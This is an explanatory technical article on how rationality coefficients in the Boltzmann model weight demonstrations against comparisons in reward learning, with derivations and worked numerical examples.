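# Rationality coefficients and the balance between demonstrations and comparisons in reward learning

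## Demonstrations, comparisons and the Boltzmann model of human choice

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what a person wants a machine to do from that person's behaviour, instead of from an objective that an engineer writes by hand. It aims to recover a *reward function*, which gives each trajectory a number for how good it is. A *trajectory* is a complete behaviour, such as a robot's sequence of states and actions or a language model's full text response. Demonstrations and comparisons are two especially common sources of evidence about the reward function. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person produces to show what they want, such as a drive across town or an example answer to a question. A *comparison* is a person's judgement of which of two trajectories is better.

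People make mistakes in both demonstrations and comparisons. They sometimes miss a turn when demonstrating a route, or choose the worse of two answers when comparing them. A method that learns from these choices therefore needs an assumption about how closely they follow the reward. Most methods express this assumption as one number, the *rationality coefficient* $\beta$. A learner that uses both sources has two coefficients, $\beta_D$ for demonstrations and $\beta_C$ for comparisons, which help determine how much each source affects the learned reward.

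### One driver, two routes

A navigation app might have to learn how a driver trades time against stress when she chooses between a motorway and a quiet road from home to the office. In this simplified example, there are only two candidate reward functions. The "hurry" function gives the motorway a reward of 1 and the quiet road 0, and the "calm" function does the reverse. The app's designers have no initial reason to favour either, so the *prior*, the distribution before any evidence, gives each a probability of one half.

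Now the app displays both routes and the driver picks the quiet road. The probability of that answer, supposing a particular reward function to be the right one, is the *likelihood*. Multiplying each candidate's prior by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the *posterior*, the updated distribution over reward functions:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

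where $c$ is the person's choice and $r$ a candidate reward function. With realistic reward functions the sum over candidates is usually too large to compute, so practitioners approximate the posterior or look only for the single reward function with the highest likelihood.

None of this can start without a formula for the likelihood, and that takes a model of the driver. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its reward:

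$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

With two options, only the difference between their rewards counts. If the better route beats the worse one by exactly 1, the formula gives these numbers:

| $\beta$ | Probability of choosing the better route | Probability of choosing the worse route | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 2.7 to 1 |
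| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 148 to 1 |

At $\beta = 0$, the reward has no influence and every option is equally likely. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, all the probability goes to the best option, or is shared among the best options if several tie. The two candidates started with equal probability, so the middle column is also the app's posterior for "calm" after the driver's answer. The same answer gives a posterior of 50%, 73% or 99.3%, depending on the value of $\beta$, which the driver did not supply.

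The coefficient is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged. Notation also varies. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) warn in a footnote to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that some papers write the coefficient as $\alpha$ and some use its inverse. The inverse, $1/\beta$, is called the *temperature*, a term from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution originated, and some papers use the letter $\beta$ for it. Confusing the two is a large mistake, because a coefficient of 0.1 describes a driver who picks the better route 52% of the time, while a temperature of 0.1 describes one who picks the worse route about once in 22,000 trips.

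### Reward-rational choice

A comparison is visibly a choice between options. A demonstration looks like something else, a performance. The idea that puts both under one formula comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, who treat nearly every kind of human feedback as a noisy choice, from some set of options, of the one with higher reward. To describe a type of feedback in this framework one has to specify a *choice set* $\mathcal{C}$, the options that the person is assumed to have chosen from, and a *grounding function* $\psi$, which maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The coefficient $\beta$ completes the model:

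$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the trajectories to which the option corresponds.

Grounding is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and much feedback is not a trajectory. Suppose someone switches a robot off halfway through a task. The choice set consists of pressing the off button and leaving it alone. Leaving it alone grounds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete, while pressing it grounds to the trajectory so far, followed by standing still until time runs out. Once both options are trajectories, the button press is evidence that standing still had the higher reward.

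For demonstrations and comparisons the grounding is trivial, as each option already is a trajectory. The choice sets are what differ. In a comparison the person has seen both members of the set:

$$P(\xi_1 \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta_C\, r(\xi_1))}{\exp(\beta_C\, r(\xi_1)) + \exp(\beta_C\, r(\xi_2))}$$

In a demonstration the set is $\Xi$, every trajectory the person could have produced:

$$P(\xi_D \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta_D\, r(\xi_D))}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta_D\, r(\xi))}$$

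The numerators have the same form and only the denominators differ, which explains why one demonstration can carry much more information than one comparison. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot must reach a goal without walking on a rug or dirtying it. In the limit of infinite $\beta$, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen trajectory must score at least as well as every alternative in the set. Choosing a path around the rug over a path across it rules out the reward functions that favour the rug, but gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug is a choice from all possible paths, including those that never reach the goal, so it also rules out the reward functions on which reaching the goal is bad.

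The extra information rests on an assumption about which alternatives the person considered, and nobody can check it directly because the person never lists them. Jeon and colleagues note that the inferred reward can suffer if the modeller's choice set contains options the person never considered or lacks ones they did. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, also point out that the sum over all possible behaviours may have infinitely many terms, and that optimising over so large a space is hard when the reward function is non-linear, as a neural network's is. They shrink the set by treating a demonstration as better than the trajectories that the learning agent itself has produced. This is easy to compute, but it changes the alternatives in the choice model's denominator, so the same $\beta_D$ leads to different conclusions.

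### Why an exponential

Many formulas would make better options more likely. Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model with an argument from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. They assume that a person falls short of the best available reward by $\varepsilon$ on average, and that the modeller knows only $\varepsilon$ about how the person errs. Many choice rules fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow, so the model assumes nothing more about the errors.

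The calculation is short. Write $p(c)$ for the probability of option $c$ and maximise the entropy $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, under the conditions that the probabilities sum to one and that the average reward $\sum_c p(c)\,r(c)$ equals the best reward minus $\varepsilon$. Attach a multiplier $\beta$ to the condition on the reward and $\lambda$ to the other, and set the derivative with respect to each $p(c)$ to zero:

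$$-\log p(c) - 1 + \beta\, r(c) + \lambda = 0$$

Hence $p(c)$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(c))$, which is the Boltzmann rule, and the multiplier $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. Unless all options are equally good, the average reward rises with $\beta$, so each $\varepsilon$ corresponds to exactly one $\beta$. A shortfall of zero corresponds to the limit of infinite $\beta$. A shortfall equal to that of random picking gives $\beta = 0$, and a larger shortfall gives a negative $\beta$, which describes a person who tends to choose bad options. For the driver with two routes one point apart, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to $\beta = 1$ and one of 0.007 to $\beta = 5$.

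The argument justifies the shape of the rule for a modeller who knows only the average shortfall. It is not evidence that real people's errors follow this rule, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The match between $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ also depends on the choice set, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use one coefficient for both demonstrations and comparisons. If the driver had one good route worth 1 and a thousand poor ones worth 0, she would choose the good route less than 0.3% of the time at $\beta = 1$. To keep her average shortfall at 0.27, $\beta$ would have to rise to about 7.9. Someone can therefore be equally competent at demonstrating and comparing, losing the same small amount of reward in each, and still have very different values of $\beta_D$ and $\beta_C$.

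### Where the model came from

The Boltzmann rule is much older than reward learning. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and that people choose whichever option feels best at that moment. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons in 1952, and researchers still call the two-option Boltzmann formula the Bradley–Terry model. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choices which implies that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what other options are available. The Boltzmann rule has this property, since the odds of $a$ over $b$ are always $\exp(\beta(r(a) - r(b)))$.

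Thurstone's and Luce's accounts are nearly the same. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, reports that Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley derived Luce's rule by giving Thurstone's disturbances a double exponential distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. Yellott then proved that no other distribution yields Luce's rule when people choose among three options as well as two. Besides its interpretation in terms of shortfall, $\beta$ can therefore be read as the inverse of the spread of the noise in a person's sense of what each option is worth.

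The model entered reward learning through *inverse reinforcement learning*, the inference of a reward function from demonstrations. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with a prior to get a full posterior over reward functions. They called the coefficient $\alpha$ and treated $1/\alpha$ as a temperature. In 2008 Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived an exponential rule from the maximum-entropy principle and fitted it to GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their rule has no separate $\beta$, which is equivalent to fixing $\beta$ at 1 and letting the scale of the rewards determine how noisy the choices are. The comparison model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on people's preferences, also commonly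 omits $\beta$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the Boltzmann assumption as the standard model of human decision-making in RLHF, with $\beta$ as a fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

### Two models of a demonstration

So far a demonstration has been one big choice among whole trajectories. Many papers instead treat it as a string of small choices, one action at a time. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, do so, as does *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), and the practice goes back to Ramachandran and Amir. The probability of a demonstration is then a product over its steps:

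$$P(\xi_D \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a)\in \xi_D} \frac{\exp(\beta_D\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta_D\, Q(s,b))}$$

The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and it depends on what the person does afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir use the optimal Q-value, which assumes that every later decision is perfect. Their demonstrator can therefore make mistakes at every step, but chooses each action as if no more mistakes will follow.

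Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, while the other two share a first road and split later. A driver who chooses among whole trajectories takes each route a third of the time. A driver who chooses action by action, using optimal Q-values, takes each of the two roads out of A half the time, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25% of the traffic. Under this second model, the percentages change on the way back from B, even though the routes are the same. When Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on withheld taxi trips, the trajectory model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance actually driven, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model, a small but statistically significant difference.

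*Soft* Q-values remove the discrepancy. They come from a demonstrator who plans with their own later randomness in mind, so that $\beta_D$ enters the planning as well as the choice of action:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^{\text{soft}}(s')\big], \qquad V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta_D}\log\sum_{b}\exp\big(\beta_D\, Q^{\text{soft}}(s,b)\big)$$

Leaving out any discount on later rewards, the soft value at the fork where the two routes split is their common reward plus $(\log 2)/\beta_D$, a bonus for having two good ways to continue. After exponentiation, the bonus doubles the weight of the shared road, so two thirds of the traffic takes it and each route is back to a third.

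This is an instance of a general result. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) prove that when actions have deterministic outcomes and the starting state is fixed, the product of soft action probabilities reduces to the trajectory-level exponential. The log-probability of each step is $\beta_D(Q^{\text{soft}} - V^{\text{soft}})$. When these terms are summed along the trajectory, the intermediate values cancel, leaving $\beta_D$ times the total reward, minus a constant. Ghosal and colleagues also use soft Q-values, but their formula gives the randomness bonus a weight of 1 instead of the $1/\beta_D$ required for the cancellation, so the match is exact only at $\beta_D = 1$.

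When outcomes are uncertain, the two models differ, and the trajectory model goes wrong. A driver who chooses a shortcut has no control over whether the bridge on it is open. Gleave and Toyer give an example with a safe path to a reward of 1 and a shortcut that leads half the time to the same reward and half the time to a loss of 100. The shortcut is worth $-49.5$ on average. But if the trajectory model is simply multiplied by the probabilities of the outcomes, the uncertainty lowers the lucky trajectory's reward by a penalty of only $\log 2$, about 0.69. If later rewards are discounted steeply enough, the model then predicts that a sensible person takes the shortcut. With a coefficient in the formula, the penalty is $(\log 2)/\beta_D$, so it shrinks as the model takes the person to be more rational. Ghosal and colleagues chose the action-by-action model because nobody can select a trajectory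 in advance when outcomes are random.

A value of $\beta_D$ therefore applies only to the model used to estimate it. In the trajectory model, $\beta_D$ multiplies the reward of a whole trajectory, whereas in the model with optimal Q-values it multiplies the expected return of a single action, assuming every later action is optimal. Fitting the two models to the same person's demonstrations will generally give different coefficients.

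## How the coefficients weight each source in the joint likelihood

Suppose the navigation app has both kinds of evidence about its driver: a few recorded drives, and a few answers to questions about pairs of routes. It needs a single reward function that accounts for all of them. Jeon and colleagues combine the evidence by multiplication. Let $c_1,\dots,c_n$ be the person's choices, and give each one its own choice set $\mathcal{C}_i$, grounding function $\psi_i$ and coefficient $\beta_i$. If every option grounds to one definite trajectory, the probability of all the choices together, given a reward function, is

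$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_i}\exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))\big)}$$

This formula, the *joint likelihood*, allows a different coefficient for every item. Brown and colleagues, whose likelihood has a similar form, hold that items of the same type from the same person should share a coefficient. That leaves two coefficients, $\beta_D$ for the driver's demonstrations and $\beta_C$ for her comparisons.

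Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the choices are independent given the reward, meaning that seeing some choices would not help someone who already knew the reward function predict the others. For demonstrations, this means that the person does not consider their earlier demonstrations when giving a new one (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*). The questions may depend on earlier answers, as long as each answer depends only on its question and the reward.

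The assumption fails when several choices share a cause other than the reward. If the driver wrongly believes that the motorway is closed, she will avoid it in every answer, and the formula counts each avoidance as new evidence that she dislikes it. At $\beta_C = 1$ and a reward gap of 1, ten such answers multiply the odds of "calm" over "hurry" by about 22,000. The product also omits the evidence in a person's choice between kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it by hand, which is also informative. They call this a *meta-choice* and model it with its own coefficient.

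The order of multiplication does not affect the posterior. Bıyık and colleagues start from a prior, multiply in the demonstrations to get a first belief about the reward, and use that belief as the prior for the comparisons. This gives the same posterior as processing everything at once. Order affects only which questions the learner asks, because the learner can choose better ones after seeing the demonstrations.

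### One demonstration against one comparison

The smallest case in which the two sources disagree has three behaviours, A, B and C, and two candidate reward functions. Reward 1 values A at 1 and the others at 0, while reward 2 values B at 1 and the others at 0. The person demonstrates A, but then prefers B to A in a comparison. The likelihoods are:

| | Under reward 1 | Under reward 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
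| Demonstrates A, out of A, B and C | $e^{\beta_D}/(e^{\beta_D}+2)$ | $1/(e^{\beta_D}+2)$ | $e^{\beta_D}$ |
| Prefers B, out of A and B | $1/(e^{\beta_C}+1)$ | $e^{\beta_C}/(e^{\beta_C}+1)$ | $e^{-\beta_C}$ |

Multiplying the two ratios and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of reward 1 over reward 2, if the prior treats them equally:

$$\log\frac{P(r_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(r_2 \mid \text{data})} = \beta_D - \beta_C$$

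With both coefficients at 1, the demonstration and the comparison cancel, and reward 1 has a probability of 0.50. For the same behavior, its probability is 0.73 at $\beta_D = 2$ and $\beta_C = 1$, and 0.18 at $\beta_D = 0.5$ and $\beta_C = 2$. With $n_D$ such demonstrations and $n_C$ such comparisons, the log-odds of reward 1 would be $n_D\beta_D - n_C\beta_C$, so one demonstration at a coefficient of 2 would offset two comparisons at a coefficient of 1.

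The coefficient simply multiplies the evidence in this example because each candidate values one option at 1 and the rest at 0, so the denominators are equal and cancel. This no longer holds if we add a third, indifferent candidate that values A, B and C all at 1. A person with this reward function demonstrates A a third of the time, whatever their coefficient. The demonstration therefore favours reward 1 over indifference by a factor of $3e^{\beta_D}/(e^{\beta_D}+2)$, which is 1.7 at $\beta_D = 1$ and 2.96 at $\beta_D = 5$, and never exceeds 3.

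The choice set enters the calculation here. With $N$ options, of which reward 1 values only A, the factor becomes

$$\frac{N e^{\beta_D}}{e^{\beta_D} + N - 1}$$

This is always below $N$ and, for a positive coefficient, below $e^{\beta_D}$. A demonstration chosen from 1,000 trajectories at $\beta_D = 5$ favours reward 1 over indifference by 129 to 1, while a comparison at the same coefficient cannot favour any reward function over indifference by more than 2 to 1. At a coefficient of 1, the factors are 2.7 and 1.5, so the large choice set loses most of its advantage. The extra worthless options would not have changed the factor between reward 1 and reward 2.

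The denominators also take the most computation, and Bıyık and colleagues leave them out when they compute their first belief. Their formula only multiplies the prior by $\exp(\beta_D\, r(\xi_D))$ for each demonstration $\xi_D$. In the example, this would give the indifferent reward function the same score as reward 1, since both assign A a reward of 1, even though the indifferent one predicts the demonstration no better than chance. A first belief calculated this way generally differs from the one the joint likelihood implies, so the same $\beta_D$ has a different effect on each.

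### The pull of a single item

Most learners have a continuous range of reward functions to search, so they need to know which way each item moves the estimate, and how far. The calculation is simplest for a linear reward, $r(\xi) = \theta\cdot\phi(\xi)$. Here $\phi(\xi)$ is a list of a trajectory's features, such as minutes on the road and number of junctions, and $\theta$ is the list of weights to learn. Writing $\phi(c)$ for the features of option $c$, the log-likelihood of one item is

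$$\ell_i(\theta) = \beta_i\,\theta\cdot\phi(c_i) - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_i}\exp\big(\beta_i\,\theta\cdot\phi(c)\big)$$

The derivative of the first term is $\beta_i\phi(c_i)$. The derivative of the second is $\beta_i$ times the average of the features, with each option counted by its probability $p_i(c)$ under the choice model. Subtracting gives

$$\nabla\ell_i(\theta) = \beta_i\Big(\phi(c_i) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_i}[\phi(c)]\Big)$$

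Each item pulls the weights towards the features of the chosen option, to the extent that those features differ from the model's prediction. For a neural network, the gradient of the reward with respect to the network's parameters replaces $\phi$. When a demonstration is modelled as a sequence of actions, each step contributes a term of the same form. With optimal Q-values, the features of an action are the total features the person would expect to collect by taking it and acting optimally afterwards.

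The coefficient appears twice in the gradient, once in front and once inside $p_i$, and the two can have opposite effects on the gradient's size. For example, if two options differ by 1 in a single feature and the current weight is 1, the reward gap is also 1. At $\beta_C = 1$, an answer favouring the better option contributes +0.27 to the gradient, and an answer favouring the worse one contributes −0.73. At $\beta_C = 10$, the contributions are +0.0005 and almost exactly −10. A high coefficient therefore gives surprising answers a large influence and expected answers almost none, which is one reason mistakes by a supposedly reliable person can be so damaging.

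Lowering a coefficient is therefore an imperfect way of discounting an item. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a separate coefficient for each comparison. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the answer, and a formula converts this estimate into a coefficient between 0 and 1, which is lower when bias is more likely. The paper describes the method as downweighting unreliable comparisons. This is accurate when the answer contradicts the current reward function or agrees with it by only a small gap. But if the answer agrees and the gap is 4, cutting the coefficient from 1 to 0.5 raises the pull per unit of feature difference from 0.018 to 0.060. The lower coefficient reduces the probability the model assigns to the answer, which increases the pull by more than the smaller coefficient decreases it. This reversal begins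 once the coefficient times the gap exceeds about 1.28.

If the estimate with the highest likelihood is finite, the pulls of all the items sum to zero there:

$$\beta_D\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\big(\phi(c_i)-\mathbb{E}_{p_i}[\phi]\big) + \beta_C\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\big(\phi(c_i)-\mathbb{E}_{p_i}[\phi]\big) = 0$$

With demonstrations alone, the $\beta_D$ in front would cancel, and changing it would only rescale the weights. With two sources, a surplus of some feature in the demonstrations can balance a deficit in the comparisons. Each unit of surplus balances $\beta_D/\beta_C$ units of deficit, and this ratio is called the *relative coefficient*. Halving $\theta$ offsets a doubling of both coefficients, so without a prior only the ratio affects the proportions among the learned weights. In the example with A, B and C, by contrast, the difference between the coefficients determined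 the outcome because the candidates had a fixed scale. A prior over $\theta$ also makes the coefficients' absolute values matter, since it assigns some scales more probability than others.

### How much an item can teach

The gradient gives the direction of the pull. How precisely an item pins down the weights depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood, because a sharply curved peak leaves little room for alternatives. When $\theta$ changes, the probability of an option changes at the rate $\beta_i\, p_i(c)\,(\phi(c) - \mathbb{E}_{p_i}[\phi])$. Differentiating the gradient once more therefore brings out a second factor of $\beta_i$:

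$$-\nabla^2\ell_i(\theta) = \beta_i^2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{c\sim p_i}[\phi(c)]$$

The right-hand side is the item's *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how much can be learned about a parameter from an observation. It equals the squared coefficient times the covariance of the features under the choice model. The information from independent items adds up, and with enough data the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the estimation error. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the version for comparisons, with a coefficient of 1, to choose which pairs of language-model responses people should label. For a comparison, the feature covariance is the feature difference times its own transpose, multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option.

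The table shows how much information a comparison and a demonstration each provide. The comparison has a reward gap of 1 and a feature difference of 1. The demonstration is chosen from one trajectory with reward 1 and a thousand with reward 0, and the same feature separates the good trajectory from the bad ones.

| Coefficient | Comparison, two options | Demonstration, 1,001 options |
|---|---|---|
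| 1 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 4.2 |

In each column, a higher coefficient has two opposing effects on the information a choice provides. It ties choices more closely to the reward, which raises the information, but it also makes them more predictable, which lowers it. When choices are nearly random, the first effect is stronger and information grows with the square of the coefficient, so a comparison source at a coefficient of 0.1 needs about four times as many answers as one at 0.2 to reach the same precision. For the comparison in the table, the information peaks at about 0.44, near a coefficient of 2.4, and then falls sharply.

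The large choice set moves the peak to a higher coefficient. At a coefficient of 1, this demonstrator, like the driver with a thousand poor routes, hardly ever finds the good trajectory, so a demonstration reveals almost nothing. The good trajectory becomes about as likely as all the poor ones together only when the coefficient reaches about 7. Near that point, a demonstration carries almost 30 times as much information as the best comparison in this example. Comparisons can therefore be the better source when the coefficient is low and demonstrations when it is high, as Ghosal and colleagues also found in simulated grid worlds.

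### Order and magnitude

A person who hardly ever errs is a poor source of information about the size of a gap, because the size shows up in the rate of mistakes. A driver with a coefficient of 10 errs about once in 22,000 answers at a gap of 1, and about once in 485 million at a gap of 2. In any realistic dataset both records would be perfect, so the app could tell which route she prefers but not by how much. By the formula above, estimating the weight to within about 0.1 takes around 240 comparisons at a coefficient of 2 and around 22,000 at a coefficient of 10.

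Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the ability of either. They propose asking about pairs with moderate differences in reward. For a given weight, the information depends only on the product of the coefficient and the feature difference. A person with a coefficient of 10 is therefore as informative as one with a coefficient of 2.4 if the options they compare are about four times closer together. Near-perfect choosers' answers to easy questions reveal little about magnitudes, but a learner that can select its questions can recover much of this information.

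Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, noisy comparisons can reveal more about the reward than error-free ones. They consider a person who compares every pair of possible trajectory fragments, down to single steps. If the person's choices follow the Boltzmann model with a known, finite coefficient, the answers determine the exact reward of every step that can occur, because the frequency of errors depends on the difference in reward between the fragments. If the person never errs, the answers do not determine the scale of the reward, and in some environments they are consistent with every transformation that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero.

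As Skalse and colleagues stress, the result depends heavily on the errors having exactly the Boltzmann form. It also depends on seeing each pair often enough to measure its error rate. Still, the magnitudes missing from a ranking matter in practice. Suppose a driver ranks a quick trip over the bridge above the long way round, and the long way round above finding the bridge closed. Whether she should risk the bridge depends on how large the two gaps between these outcomes are, which can't be learned from the ranking, however many times she repeats it.

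### Coefficients and loss weights

There is a more direct way of making one source count for more. A *loss weight* $w$ multiplies the whole log-likelihood of a source from outside the choice model:

$$\log P_D(r) + \log P_C(r) \quad\longrightarrow\quad w\,\log P_D(r) + \log P_C(r)$$

where $P_D$ and $P_C$ are the likelihoods of the demonstrations and of the comparisons. The pull of each demonstration becomes $w\beta_D(\phi(c_i)-\mathbb{E}_{p_i}[\phi])$ and its curvature $w\beta_D^2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p_i}[\phi]$. For any given reward function, $w$ leaves the predicted choice frequencies $p_i$ alone, while $\beta_D$ changes them. A loss weight of 3 has the same effect as entering every demonstration three times. A coefficient of 3 is instead a claim about the person, namely that their choices follow the reward more closely.

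Doubling $w$ and doubling $\beta_D$ can move the learned reward in opposite directions, even though they have identical effects on the odds between reward 1 and reward 2 in the A, B and C example. Suppose that A and B are the only possible trajectories, so that both sources have the same choice set. The person demonstrates A nine times out of ten and prefers A in six comparisons out of ten. The learner has to estimate how much better A is than B.

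| Setting | Estimated gap | Predicted share of A in demonstrations | Predicted share of A in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_D = \beta_C = 1$, $w = 1$ | 1.10 | 75% | 75% |
| $\beta_D = \beta_C = 1$, $w = 3$ | 1.55 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| $\beta_D = 3$, $\beta_C = 1$, $w = 1$ | 0.66 | 88% | 66% |

At a coefficient of 1, demonstrations that choose A 90% of the time imply a gap of 2.20, and the loss weight pulls the estimate towards that figure. At a coefficient of 3, the same share implies a gap of only 0.73, because a more reliable person would choose A that often even with a smaller gap, so the estimate falls. The third setting also comes close to reproducing both observed shares. The loss weight cannot do this because the learner still predicts a single share for both sources.

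A weighted likelihood no longer models anyone's choices, because its probabilities need not sum to one. With a gap of 1 and a coefficient of 1, the two answers to a comparison have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Raising these to the power $w = 2$ gives 0.53 and 0.07, which sum to 0.61. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes the same defect in image classifiers and other classification models, where raising the likelihood to a power above one can make the class probabilities sum to much less than one.

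*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) compares this *tempered* likelihood with a *smoothed* one, which rescales the scores before normalising them, as $\beta$ does. Of the two, only the tempered likelihood can make the posterior arbitrarily sharp after a single observation. The same holds for comparisons. Whatever the coefficient, one answer can favour a reward function over indifference by at most 2 to 1, but with a loss weight of 10, a coefficient of 1 and a gap of 1, it can do so by about 45 to 1.

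Loss weights can still be legitimate. The driver who believed that the motorway was closed gave ten answers that carried about as much information as one, and a loss weight of 0.1 would correct for the double counting. Lowering her coefficient instead would be wrong, because it would describe her as erratic when her answers were perfectly consistent. But a loss weight needs a reason of this kind from outside the choice model, whereas a learner can at least partly check a coefficient against how often people choose each option.

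Baur and colleagues present the joint likelihood as a way to do without loss weights. In their view, the data and the noise parameters determine how much each source counts. This is true of the joint likelihood itself, but the objective they write down averages the log-likelihood over each dataset before adding the datasets together, which implicitly gives a source with $n$ items a loss weight of $1/n$. Their grid worlds have one demonstration and 64 comparisons, so the demonstration counts 64 times as much, relative to each comparison, as it would in the joint likelihood.

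### Infinite coefficients

At the far end of the scale, the weighting disappears. An infinite coefficient turns each choice into a hard constraint, so the combined data rule out every reward function that fails any of the inequalities

$$r(\psi_i(c_i)) \ge r(\psi_i(c)) \qquad \text{for every item } i \text{ and every } c \in \mathcal{C}_i$$

The data leave the prior unchanged among the reward functions they do not rule out, except for a penalty for ties. Ghosal and colleagues show that a choice from $k$ options tied for best contributes a factor of $1/k$. An inequality from a demonstration has the same effect as one from a comparison, and repeating it adds nothing.

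For a linear reward, each inequality restricts the weights to one side of a plane through the origin, and the combined data leave the intersection of these half-spaces. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* measures the reward's remaining ambiguity by the volume of this region. In its grid-world example, five demonstrations left a smaller region than five items of any other kind tested, because each demonstration supplies many inequalities and each comparison only one. However, the paper proves that with unlimited data, comparisons leave a strictly smaller region than demonstrations. Demonstrations from a perfect demonstrator only rank the best trajectories above others with the same starting point, while comparisons can also rank two mediocre trajectories or two that start in different places.

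A learner can satisfy the inequalities without infinite coefficients. Brown and colleagues prove that if their training loss, the negative log-likelihood plus a smoothing term, is below $\log 2$, then every learned reward difference has the sign that the feedback implies. For comparisons, this is because a reward function that ties a pair or ranks it the wrong way round gives the person's actual answer a probability of at most one half, which alone adds at least $\log 2$ to the loss.

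All this assumes that some useful reward function satisfies every inequality. In the example with A, B and C, the demonstration requires A to be at least as good as B, and the comparison requires the reverse. Only reward functions that tie A and B satisfy both, which rules out reward 1 and reward 2. If those are the only candidates, there is no posterior left to compute, and the answer depends on how the coefficients approach infinity. If they stay equal as they grow, the log-odds remain at zero, but if $\beta_D$ stays twice as large as $\beta_C$, the log-odds grow without limit and the probability of reward 1 approaches 1.

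The same thing happens in larger problems whenever the data conflict. For a large coefficient, the negative log-likelihood of an item is close to $\beta_i$ times the amount by which the chosen option falls short of the best one in its choice set. If no candidate reward function satisfies all the inequalities, the most likely one approximately minimises

$$\beta_D \times (\text{total shortfall in demonstrations}) + \beta_C \times (\text{total shortfall in comparisons})$$

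The relative coefficient then sets the trade-off between the two sources. At $\beta_D/\beta_C = 2$, the learner will add up to two units of shortfall in the comparisons to remove one from the demonstrations.

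## What goes wrong when a coefficient is set too high or too low

The coefficients were given in the examples so far, but in practice someone has to choose them. Ghosal and colleagues report that earlier work often used a single value, such as 1, for every type of feedback. A small example that can be solved exactly shows the effect this can have.

### One reward gap, two error rates

Suppose that both sources choose between the same two behaviours, A and B, and the learner has to estimate the reward gap, meaning how much better A is than B. The person demonstrates A 60 times out of 100 and prefers A in 90 comparisons out of 100. Their true coefficients are $\beta_D = 0.1845$ and $\beta_C = 1$. In the Boltzmann model the log-odds of choosing A are the coefficient times the gap, so each source gives its own estimate:

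$$\frac{\ln(60/40)}{0.1845} = 2.20 \qquad\qquad \frac{\ln(90/10)}{1} = \ln 9 = 2.20$$

The sources agree. The person wants the same thing in both cases, but is worse at demonstrating it than at recognising it.

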